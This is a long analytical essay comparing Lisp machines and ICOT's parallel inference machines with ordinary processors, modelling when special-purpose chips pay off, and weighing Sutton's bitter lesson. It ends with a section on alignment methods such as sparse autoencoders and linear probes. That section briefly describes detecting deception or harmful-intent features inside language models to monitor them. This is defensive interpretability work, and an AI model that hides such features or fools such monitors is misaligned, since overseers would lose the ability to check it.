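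Chikayama and Fujise thought the underlying cause was that the designers of many operating systems had assumed a computer would run sequential programs, or several independent ones at once. Even operating systems made for parallel computers kept some of the resulting limitations. These systems worked well enough for parallel scientific calculations, because nearly all of those had a predictable workload and programmers could decide in advance which processor would send what, and when. But a program searching for a proof discovers which work is needed only as it goes along. It may also start on a possibility that later turns out to be irrelevant, and then have to signal other processors to stop.

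So the PIMs did give this kind of program something that commercial systems lacked, but providing it did not require special processors. Chikayama and Fujise thought that the signals already in Unix were basically sufficient, if operating systems used them consistently. Even on the poorer systems, programs that needed little communication between processors sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. This was often true of the theorem prover MGTP, which ICOT moved to KLIC along with a version designed for slower networks.

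None of this shows whether commercial multiprocessors could nearly match the PIMs, as Warren guessed. Chikayama reported that KLIC ran on shared-memory machines from Sun and DEC, but didn't give running times for the same application on both a PIM and one of those machines.

### One PIM element and one workstation

Published speeds allow a rougher comparison between an ordinary workstation and a single PIM element, using the range of 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second from ICOT's *What is PIM?*. Van Roy did not publish LIPS figures, which he considered unreliable, but his results make it possible to work them out. DEC-10 Prolog took 53.7 milliseconds for the 496 inferences of naive reverse:

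- 496 ÷ 0.0537 ≈ 9,240 LIPS for DEC-10 Prolog
- 9,240 × 120 ≈ 1.1 million LIPS for Aquarius on a SPARCstation 1+, which was 120 times as fast

The same calculation gives the other speeds in this table.

| System | Processor | Speed on list programs |
|---|---|---|
| KL1 | one PIM/p or PIM/m element | 0.3 to 0.6 million reductions per second |
| Quintus 2.5 | SPARC | 0.30 million LIPS |
| SICStus 2.1 | SPARC | 0.36 million LIPS |
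| Aquarius | SPARC | 1.1 million LIPS |
| Aquarius | R3000 | 1.7 million LIPS |
| Parma | R3000 | 3.0 million LIPS |

The SPARC workstation was therefore about 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as a PIM element when running Aquarius, but with the commercial systems that most people used, its speed was near the bottom of the element's range. The workstation's clock also ran faster, at 25 MHz compared with a planned 16.7 MHz for PIM/p. If speed rose in proportion to clock rate, a PIM/p element at 25 MHz would have performed 450,000 to 900,000 reductions per second, still fewer than the workstation performed with Aquarius.

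An inference in KL1 is not quite the same unit as an inference in Prolog. The test programs differ only slightly, since 465 of the 496 inferences in naive reverse are calls to the list-joining program that ICOT used for its own figures. The larger difference is that a Prolog inference may involve full unification and backtracking, which KL1 does not provide. Warren therefore described KL1's inferences as not quite as powerful as Prolog's, and Tärnlund also said that the PIM's LIPS might not be the original kind. But a KL1 system has to be able to suspend any call, and the PIM elements, unlike Aquarius, were also set up for parallel work. Naive reverse uses neither Prolog's backtracking nor KL1's suspension, so the units are more comparable on this program than they would be on most.

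KLIC runs KL1, so its speed can be compared with a PIM element's in the same units. If KLIC was twice as fast as SICStus on this program, as it was on the standard benchmarks, it would have performed about 700,000 reductions per second on the same workstation. That is more than a PIM element performed, though again without any provision for parallel work.

At ICOT's figure of 250 million reductions per second, a whole PIM/p, with its 512 elements, was as fast as about 225 SPARC workstations running Aquarius, provided that the job needed no communication. A single ordinary computer took much longer to reach that speed. SICStus Prolog's performance page reports 303 million LIPS on naive reverse for version 4.6, running on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7.

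### What outlived the machines

Some methods developed for the special machines needed no special hardware. The clearest case in Lisp is garbage collection. Tags helped Symbolics's collector, but software can do the same job. Like that collector, those for Java and other widely used languages now concentrate on recently created data and use barriers.

ICOT's record on memory recovery is more mixed. Haridi and Sundstrom singled out as innovative the use of a bit to show whether data had more than one reference. KLIC's designers abandoned it because continuous recovery had not saved enough time and newer research suggested that a compiler could work out most of the same information in advance. They kept ICOT's method for data shared between separate memories. Each processor uses ordinary addresses for its own data and keeps a table of the items that other processors refer to. Those processors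 refer to an item only by its place in the table. When the garbage collector moves the item, it updates the table and does not have to notify the other processors, so each processor can collect garbage independently.

Common Lisp, a dialect meant from the start to run on many kinds of computer, also survived. Moon and Weinreb of Symbolics helped design it in the early 1980s with Fahlman, Gabriel and Guy Steele, and it became an American national standard in 1994. Programmers could therefore move from Lisp machines to other computers and keep using the language. KL1 users could not do the same until KLIC appeared, after the main project had ended.

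KL1 and its core, Guarded Horn Clauses, had more influence on other languages. Warren's group at Bristol used the central idea of Guarded Horn Clauses in Andorra-I, which combined it with Prolog's search. Körner and colleagues count research on concurrent constraint languages among the project's technical successes. In a constraint language, the programmer states conditions that the answer must meet, such as X + Y = 10 and X > 7, and the system uses each condition to narrow the possible values. ICOT's own constraint languages included CAL, which Gallaire praised as one of the few that could handle non-linear equations, and GDCC, which ran on PIM/m.

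Tick thought the most important result was the people. Companies sent engineers to ICOT for a few years at a time, where they worked with staff from rival firms, used electronic mail, published internationally and met university researchers, all of which was unusual for Japanese corporate laboratories in the early 1980s. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates, and several became professors at major Japanese universities. Some changed employers, which surprised companies used to lifetime employment. Tick called these views unsubstantiated opinions, and he could not know what the same engineers would have achieved elsewhere. Haridi and Sundstrom identified one skill that was clearly useful outside ICOT, which was keeping the caches of many processors consistent with one another. Several of the PIMs did this, and by 1992 so did the successful commercial parallel machines.

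## When does special-purpose hardware pay for itself?

The VLSI-BAM's special features made Prolog programs run about 1.7 times as fast, but ordinary processors were getting faster every year. Whether such a speedup was worth paying for depended on how long it would last and how many customers would share the cost.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a special chip is s times as fast as an ordinary one. It stays the same, while ordinary chips get faster by a fraction g each year. After t years, ordinary chips are (1 + g)^t times as fast as they were at the start. They catch up when this equals s, so the lead lasts

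t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

Growth rates for ordinary processors come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the first chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. The chapter tracks the processors' speed on a standard set of integer programs.

| Period | Growth per year | A 1.7-fold lead lasts | A tenfold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.3 years | 5.5 years |
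| 2003–2011 | 23% | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 4.7 years | 20 years |
| since 2015 | 9% | 6.2 years | 27 years |

The latest growth rate is uncertain. In 2019 growth seemed to have slowed to 3% a year, and at that rate a 1.7-fold lead would last about 18 years.

The fastest growth in speed began in 1986, just as Symbolics's product revenue peaked. Until then, speeds had risen by about 25% a year, and at that rate a 1.7-fold lead lasts 2.4 years. When ICOT's planners settled their plan in 1981, they could hardly have known that the pace would soon double. According to the textbook, better chip technology accounted for growth of about 35% a year, and better processor designs, including RISC, accounted for the rest.

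Two workstations on the textbook's chart show how quickly this happened. The chart rates the Sun 4/260, which outran the Symbolics 3600 on every benchmark run on both, at 9 times the speed of an early Vax. It rates a Hewlett-Packard workstation released about four years later at 51 times that speed.

A small team may also need longer than a large chip maker to bring out a new processor, and each extra year takes a year off its lead. If engineers design a chip to be 1.7 times as fast as current processors, and ordinary chips get 52% faster each year, a 15-month delay erases the advantage.

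ICOT's workstations had this problem. The PSI-III appeared about four years after the PSI-II and was two to three times as fast. At 52% growth a year, ordinary processors would have become 5.3 times as fast in that time. So ICOT's workstations lost ground against them by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7, more than special hardware had gained for Prolog on the KCM or the VLSI-BAM. This comparison is rough, because the textbook's test programs were not written in Prolog.

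A company could keep its lead indefinitely if it replaced its special-purpose chip as often as its competitors replaced their general-purpose ones, because better manufacturing helps both kinds. But paying for all those new designs was difficult.

### Fixed costs and the number of chips sold

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, added these costs to the comparison. In their model, a buyer can choose one special chip or spend the same money on a series of ordinary chips, replacing each with a faster one after a few years. The special chip costs more because its maker has to recover the cost of designing it from fewer sales. The model uses these quantities:

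- F is the fixed cost of developing the special chip, about $30 million. This assumes slightly old manufacturing technology, since the latest would have cost about $80 million in 2018.
- N is the number of special chips sold.
- c is the cost of making one more chip of either kind, about $50.
- m is how long a buyer keeps an ordinary chip, about four years.

An ordinary chip's share of fixed costs is about equal to the cost of making it, so its total cost is 2c, or $100. A special chip costs c + F/N. If both makers charge the same markup, the price of one special chip pays for ordinary chips for

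T = m × (c + F/N) / 2c years.

The special chip breaks even if it does as much work in those T years as the ordinary chips do. This requires a speed-up of

s = ((1 + g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g)).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the ordinary chips over the whole period, compared with their speed at the start.

Suppose a company sells 83,000 special chips. Each has to recover $361 of the fixed cost, which brings its total cost to $411, or 4.1 times that of an ordinary chip. T is then about 16.5 years. US government price data imply that processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004. At that rate, the special chip has to be about 100 times as fast to break even. From 2008 to 2013 the improvement was only 8% a year, and a chip that was twice as fast would have been enough. Thompson and Spanuth also calculated how many chips a company would have to sell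 for a given speed-up:

| Speed-up | Sales needed at 48% growth | Sales needed at 8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

These thresholds are too high, at least for small speed-ups. At sales of a million, each special chip carries only $30 of the fixed cost, so it costs $80. It is cheaper than the $100 ordinary chip and twice as fast, yet in the model it only breaks even. This is because the model treats ordinary chips as improving continuously, whereas a real buyer's chip stays the same until it is replaced.

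If each ordinary chip instead keeps its original speed for four years, the speed-up needed at sales of 83,000 falls from about 100 times to 49 times at the earlier growth rate, and from 2 times to 1.7 times at the later one. The model also gives work done in the sixteenth year the same value as work done in the first, so someone who needed results soon might have bought a special chip with a much smaller speed-up. The model is therefore better evidence that the required speed-up fell steeply than of its exact size.

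With the same correction, a gain of 1.7 times would have required sales of about 410,000 chips at 48% growth, or 85,000 at 8%, to pay for itself. Far fewer Lisp machines (about 7,000 by 1988) and PSI workstations (just over 800) were sold, although chips also cost less to develop in the 1980s.

Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth assumed $11 per line, which comes to about $1 million for a 100,000-line program and $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. This cost also discourages people from switching back from a special chip.

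Specialized products can replace a general-purpose one that improves slowly, as happened with electric motors. In the early twentieth century, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a motor for $11.50 that could power various household appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. But powerful motors remained expensive, so no single cheap design could run both a small fan and a blender, and manufacturers began making a different motor for each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth argue that computers instead moved toward general-purpose designs, mainly because their performance per dollar improved so fast.

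### Why ordinary processors slowed down

Until about 2004, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without increasing the power used by each square millimetre of a chip, because smaller transistors needed less voltage and current. Eventually, engineers could not reduce these further without making the circuits unreliable, so higher speeds meant more heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled its fast single-processor designs and, like other companies, started putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

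Extra cores help only if a program can use them. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends 10% of its time on steps that cannot run in parallel can never become more than ten times as fast, however many cores it has. Ordinary programmers now had to divide their programs' work among cores, as ICOT's researchers had been doing since the 1980s.

Transistor counts also grew more slowly. If Moore's law had held after 2010, a microprocessor in 2022 would have had about 106 billion transistors, but Apple's M2 had 20 billion. Hennessy and Patterson conclude in their textbook that specialisation is the only way left to improve speed, energy use and cost significantly.

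### Matrix multiplication and type checks

Slower growth helps every kind of special-purpose chip, but it did not bring back Prolog processors. The chips that succeeded run neural networks, which gain much more from special circuits than Prolog does.

If hardware eliminates a fraction f of a program's running time, the program runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Handling tags took 22% of the running time in Steenkiste and Hennessy's Lisp programs, so eliminating that work would make them only about 1.3 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires eliminating 90% of the running time. That is possible for neural networks because they spend most of their time on one operation, multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

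Multiplying two matrices with 256 rows and columns takes about 16.8 million multiplications but involves only 131,072 input numbers, so a chip can fetch each number once and use it 256 times. It can also do many of the multiplications at the same time, and their order is known in advance. By contrast, a program that joins two lists reads each cell of the first list once, does almost nothing with it, and cannot find the next cell until it has read the address stored in the current cell.

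Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable for special hardware: it can run in parallel, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses, and can use less precise numbers. Neural networks have all four. Some symbolic programs, such as the theorem prover MGTP, did run well in parallel, but they followed unpredictable paths and made many scattered memory accesses. They also could not use less precise numbers, since a slightly wrong address leads to the wrong data.

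Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), in use since 2015, shows how much these properties help. Its main circuit is a grid of 65,536 units, each of which can multiply two eight-bit numbers and add the result to a running total in every cycle. On Google's own neural networks, the TPU was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and used less than half the power. By the simple formula, a 29-fold lead would last about eight years even at the growth rate of the 1990s, and 39 years at 9% a year.

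Graphics processing units (GPUs) are less specialised. NVIDIA's P100, a GPU from 2016, could do 3,584 calculations at once, against 28 for an Intel server processor, although the P100's clock was only about a third as fast. The P100 could also move almost ten times as much data to and from memory per second. But each access to its nearest cache took at least six times as many cycles, which would have seriously slowed a Prolog program that keeps following addresses. NVIDIA reported that GPUs made one plasma physics program five times as fast and AlexNet, a neural network that recognises images, more than 35 times as fast. Both programs suited GPUs, and NVIDIA stood to gain from good results.

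### How games paid for the first GPUs

Nearly every personal computer already had a GPU to draw images on the screen, and demand from gamers had helped pay for its development, so neural-network researchers did not have to finance it. GPUs also happened to suit neural networks, the kind of luck that the computer scientist Sara Hooker has called a "hardware lottery".

A mass market was not always enough to make special-purpose hardware succeed. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3 from 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because the Cell was hard to program. GPUs were also hard to use for anything but graphics until NVIDIA and others produced languages such as CUDA for programming other kinds of calculation.

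AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry of the year before. Its designers used GPUs to train a much larger network than an ordinary processor could have trained in the same time. Neural networks on GPUs won the contest every year after that, and companies soon wanted far more GPUs.

Google had enough work for an even more specialised chip. In 2013 it estimated that it would have to double its data centre capacity if people used its voice search for three minutes a day. Experts put the fixed cost of the TPU at tens of millions of dollars, which was probably much less than the extra data centres would have cost. Google also knew in advance how many chips it would need, because it was its own customer. Symbolics leased its offices and factory without knowing how many machines it would sell.

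Special circuits also spread by becoming part of mass-produced chips, as Holmer and colleagues had hoped their Prolog features would. By 2018, general-purpose processors took up less than a fifth of the area of an iPhone's main chip. Much of the rest held circuits for specific jobs such as graphics, motion sensing and neural networks. Apple could spread their cost over every phone it sold, including phones whose owners seldom used those circuits.

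### Are AI chips now the commodity?

Games no longer pay for most of this development. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centre sales made up $107.6 billion, so everything else, including games, came to about 7%. Operating expenses, which include research and development, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. NVIDIA can therefore afford to produce new designs frequently, which Symbolics could not afford to do.

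GPUs are now a commodity in the way that Sun's workstations were. NVIDIA sells them in large numbers to many customers, who can run almost any neural network and many scientific programs on them. They are not a commodity in the economist's sense of interchangeable goods sold at close to cost. NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8%, so its products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make. Its sales also depend heavily on a few very large buyers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that operators of the largest data centres accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's revenue.

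For neural networks, the GPU is now the standard product that a more specialised chip has to beat. A company designing such a chip therefore has to consider how fast GPUs improve, rather than the 9% a year at which general-purpose processors do. If GPUs improve by 50% a year, a chip that is 1.7 times as fast as a current GPU will lose its lead in about 16 months, much as a Prolog processor would have in 1990.

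High GPU prices help today's challengers, though. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all designed their own AI chips. Of every $1 billion such a company spends on NVIDIA's products, only about $250 million covers the cost of making them. If the company could have equally fast chips made for that $250 million, it could spend several hundred million dollars on the design and still save money. Even chips half as fast would do about twice as much work per dollar as NVIDIA's, before counting the costs of design and electricity. Lisp machine makers had no comparable opportunity, because Sun's workstations were already cheaper than theirs.

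Google now also sells its chips to others. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reported that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had reached $30.7 billion and that the company called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to its growth, a phrase that doesn't specify how large those sales are. A TPU system includes hardware, system software and compilers, so Google, like Symbolics, sells a complete package. But its customers have less to rewrite, because programmers usually describe a neural network in a general framework such as TensorFlow, and a compiler can translate that description for either a GPU or a TPU.

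The remaining risk is that the work the hardware was designed for will change. An AI chip with circuits for today's neural networks could lose its value if researchers adopted a method that needed different operations. A GPU would probably remain more useful because it is less specialised. Lisp machines and PIMs would have faced this problem even if they had stayed faster than ordinary computers, because most AI research later moved to neural networks, which have little use for hardware that checks tags or follows chains of addresses.

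## Is this history an example of the bitter lesson?

### Sutton's argument

Neural networks had taken over most AI research by the time Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay concludes from the field's first 70 years that general methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually do much better than methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

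Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay about the same. If it did, one of the few ways to improve a program would be to add more human knowledge about the task. Doing this is satisfying and works at first, but the gains later level off. Meanwhile, in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and someone uses it to scale up a simpler method. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can use almost unlimited computation: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

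Researchers could combine human knowledge with these methods, but Sutton thinks that in practice the two compete for researchers' time and loyalty. He also thinks built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

He gives four examples. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost out to deep search in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search won out in Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, entrants who relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learned what to look for replaced early programs that looked for edges or for shapes their designers had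 chosen.

### Two separate defeats

Counting Lisp machines as a fifth example confuses their failure with the crash in expert systems. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says expert systems crashed because they needed specialised hardware and could not compete with cheaper desktop computers. But Lisp machines were the product that could not compete with desktop computers, which could run expert systems too.

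In that first defeat, which was largely over by the early 1990s, special hardware lost to ordinary hardware running the same Lisp and Prolog programs. This is not evidence against symbolic methods, because a set of rules for diagnosing engine faults reaches the same conclusions on a Sun as on a Symbolics machine. Cheaper computers should have helped symbolic AI by letting more people use it.

The second defeat, the one Sutton describes, took much longer. Hand-written knowledge lost to learning from data, first in speech recognition and then, after AlexNet's success in 2012, in image recognition. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that his essay owed at least as much to the period of symbolic AI he had lived through as to the recent success of neural networks.

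Better hardware would probably not have prevented the second defeat. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules. By 2017 it had 24.5 million rules, an average of about 740,000 a year, and IEEE Spectrum judged it nowhere near general intelligence. At the growth rate in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, ordinary processors became about 1,200 times as fast between 1986 and 2003 alone. Cyc could use that speed to reason with its rules, but people still had to write them.

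Logic programming had a similar opportunity. A desktop PC running SICStus Prolog now performs more inferences per second than ICOT's headline figure for the whole PIM/p. If slow inference had been the main obstacle to the Fifth Generation's ambitions, cheap PCs should have removed it.

The two defeats do share a cause, which is that computation became much cheaper within the life of a project. Between ICOT's opening in 1982 and its final conference in 1992, ordinary processors became about 30 times as fast, again by the textbook's rates. Special hardware had sped up Prolog by far less.

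Another part of the history fits Sutton's lesson badly. The Parma compiler ran Prolog faster on an ordinary processor than Aquarius did on a Prolog chip, and it contained more expert knowledge of Prolog than its predecessors. That human knowledge helped it beat the special hardware. Because the knowledge was in software, it could also be moved to a faster processor when one came out.

### Deep Blue's chips and its chess knowledge

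Sutton's first example, the chess computer Deep Blue, used special hardware, as his essay mentions. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. In a typical search 12 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, the general-purpose processors searched the first eight moves and the chips searched the last four. Because the number of positions grows quickly with depth, the chips examined more than 99% of them. In searches lasting over a minute, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second.

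Deep Blue's chess chips gained far more than tag hardware did. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that a general-purpose computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to do a chess chip's work on one position. The chip took about ten clock cycles, because its circuits worked out many things about the board at once. At 2.5 million positions per second, one chip did the work of a computer running 100 billion instructions per second. Most of Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at 120 MHz. If each completed two instructions per cycle, matching one chess chip would have taken about 400 of them. With ordinary processors gaining 52% a year, a 400-fold lead would last about 14 years, about ten times as long as the VLSI-BAM's lead.

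So specialized hardware can win without contradicting the bitter lesson. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, but they did so mostly by search, one of Sutton's two general methods. GPUs and TPUs similarly speed up learning, the other method.

Deep Blue is a less convincing example of computation beating human knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, and the team created and weighted most of them by hand. For example, a rook is stronger when no pawn blocks its column. If the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the column, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an open column. Campbell and colleagues wrote that this detail was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games influenced the machine's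 early moves.

An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the patterns and their weights. Hsu wrote that the chip design put chess knowledge ahead of speed. But the new machine also had more than twice as many chips, so nobody can say which change won the match, and Campbell and colleagues credited no single factor. Sutton is right that Deep Blue depended on search on a huge scale, but his account leaves out how much its builders also relied on human knowledge of chess.

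AlphaZero is a much better example of the bitter lesson. According to a 2026 Econlib article, it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy, and surpassed earlier systems built on human expertise.

Chess has since produced a possible counterexample. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, describes how the program Stockfish overtook Leela, which had taught itself the game with a large neural network. Stockfish's developers trained a network hundreds of times smaller and used it in their own very efficient search. Breunig argues that they won by rejecting scale. This is a good argument against assuming that the biggest network always wins, but the developers had also replaced their hand-written evaluation of positions with a learned one and kept searching, which is close to what Sutton would have advised.

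### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers another explanation, which is that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it is no better than the ideas that lose.

Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. But few researchers worked on deep networks for another two decades. Hooker blames ordinary processors, which were bad at multiplying matrices, and programming languages such as Lisp and Prolog, which made networks awkward to write. A few groups built special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. GPUs then made deep networks practical. Hooker notes that a 2012 Google project used 16,000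 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another project did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker and Sutton would give much the same explanation for the fate of Lisp machines, that general-purpose hardware improved rapidly. Hooker counts chess machines as an exception, because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors.

The two accounts differ over how much better-suited machines could have helped symbolic AI. If hardware often decides which ideas win, such machines should have given it a good chance of staying ahead, but if Sutton is right, hand-written knowledge would have levelled off on any machine. Lisp machines and the PIMs come close to a test of this, because American firms and the Japanese government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware for symbolic AI, and it still lost. Its programs also ran nearly as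 well on ordinary processors, so hardware can have made only a modest difference to them.

Hooker claims that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the available languages and machines, not that it failed for lack of hardware. Her claim seems right about the languages but more doubtful about the machines, since around 1980 many people in the field thought ordinary computers were badly suited to symbolic AI. Some of them blamed the single channel between processor and memory, the same bottleneck that Hooker blames for holding back neural networks.

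Her account explains the timing of neural networks better than Sutton's does. His argument also implies a delay, because learning needs a lot of computation, and Google's use of 16,000 cores shows that someone rich enough could eventually have got it from ordinary processors. But those processors were no longer improving quickly. A 1,000-fold increase in speed takes about 16 years at 52% a year and 80 years at 9%. Without GPUs, most researchers would probably have waited much longer. Sutton writes that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", but since about 2004 this has depended on companies designing the right kind of chip, and they originally designed GPUs for another purpose.

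Some ideas may be losing the hardware lottery now. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects better when they are rotated. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers concentrated on multiplying matrices. Today's chips therefore make some ideas harder to try. We don't know whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips, and Hooker admits that such questions are difficult to answer.

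### How much human knowledge do learning systems contain?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems need as much human ingenuity as older ones, just in different places. People design the networks, choose how to train them and label the examples. Many image-recognition networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture, so the network can recognise a cat wherever it appears. Brooks estimated that training would take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn this for itself.

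Sutton had already accepted in his essay that vision networks use convolution. The better reply to Brooks is that some kinds of human work apply much more widely than others. One researcher's idea about filters helps with every object in every picture, while a rule in Cyc covers only its own small part of the world. Brooks has a stronger case about labelling pictures, which is closer to writing rules.

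Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing down, and that special chips would tie their owners to one network design, so that each new problem would need new hardware. The slowdown was real, but GPUs and TPUs have turned out to run a wide range of networks. Capsule networks show that this flexibility has limits. His broader point is hard to dispute: researchers should count the total cost of a method, as buyers did when they chose a Sun over a Symbolics machine.

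Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the question again because they learn from text that people wrote. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton from a "soft" one. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Few language researchers seem to believe this, and there is good evidence against it. For instance, Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* notes that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and Rogers doubts that language models support even this claim.

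Her argument is about where the data come from. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who won. Text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers adds that developers now choose training text to raise scores on particular tests, which she compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. She thinks text generated by another model doesn't remove the problem, because it can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people. She concludes that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge.

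Rogers makes a convincing argument against treating language models as proof that human knowledge doesn't matter. Her argument is weaker against Sutton's original claim, which was about knowledge that researchers themselves build into their programs. Lenat's team had to write rules specially for Cyc, whereas most people who wrote web pages wrote them for other people, and a learning program can use those pages without a researcher having to understand each one. Rogers also limits her conclusion to subjects in which human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn. It applies less to mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer without human help.

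Sutton is undecided about language models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him about people who cite the essay as a reason to scale up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, and said they are "clearly a way of using massive computation" but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected them to run short of human text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another example of his lesson. In the 2026 interview he called them both a positive and a negative example.

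Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into that approach. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* counters that a system that learns from people avoids repeating an enormous amount of computation that evolution and human culture have already done.

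The evidence so far supports Patel's suggestion, at least in mathematics. He pointed out that language models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because finding a proof is a clear goal, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. Those systems might supply expert knowledge as fast as computing power grew, which human researchers never could. Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

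## Which purpose-built alignment approaches have been overtaken by general machine learning?

Most research on alignment, the effort to keep AI systems safe and doing what people intend, now concerns large language models. These models learn their behaviour in training rather than following rules that a programmer could read and check.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between alignment research and Lisp machines or the Fifth Generation project, so the analogy is untested. People in the field do argue about the bitter lesson, Sutton's claim that general methods using growing computation win in the end. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts the same for alignment. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, wants to guide training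 by understanding what a model is learning. Its *Intentional Design* says this is consistent with the bitter lesson because the company does not plan to build human preconceptions into the model.

Lisp machines were easy to compare with ordinary computers, because a Sun and a Symbolics machine could run the same program and produce the same answer, and anyone could time them. Alignment methods are seldom as easy to compare. A general method may make a model behave better without doing what the special method was meant to do, such as explain the behaviour. So in each of the four cases below, it matters whether the general method did the same job.

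### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds instead to a pattern across the whole list, and that these patterns overlap.

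A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to separate these patterns, which researchers call features:

1. It multiplies the activation by learned weights to get a score for each feature. An SAE typically has between 16,000 and a million features.
2. It sets low scores to zero, which leaves anything from about ten to a few hundred features active.
3. It multiplies each active feature's pattern by its score and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activation.

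Training adjusts the weights to minimise

squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

where λ controls how strongly training favours using few features. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Afterwards, another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "Arabic text".

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that Anthropic used one such feature to make a chatbot that always brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers could also find features for deception or harmful intent, they might be able to watch for them and turn them down. According to *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into research on the inner workings of models, but by 2024 and 2025 the early clarity had gone.

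Simpler methods could do some of this. Researchers can detect a concept by training a linear probe. They collect examples, mark which ones contain the concept, and fit a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present. This is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. To change what a model writes, a developer can put an instruction in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour.

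### Tests against simpler methods

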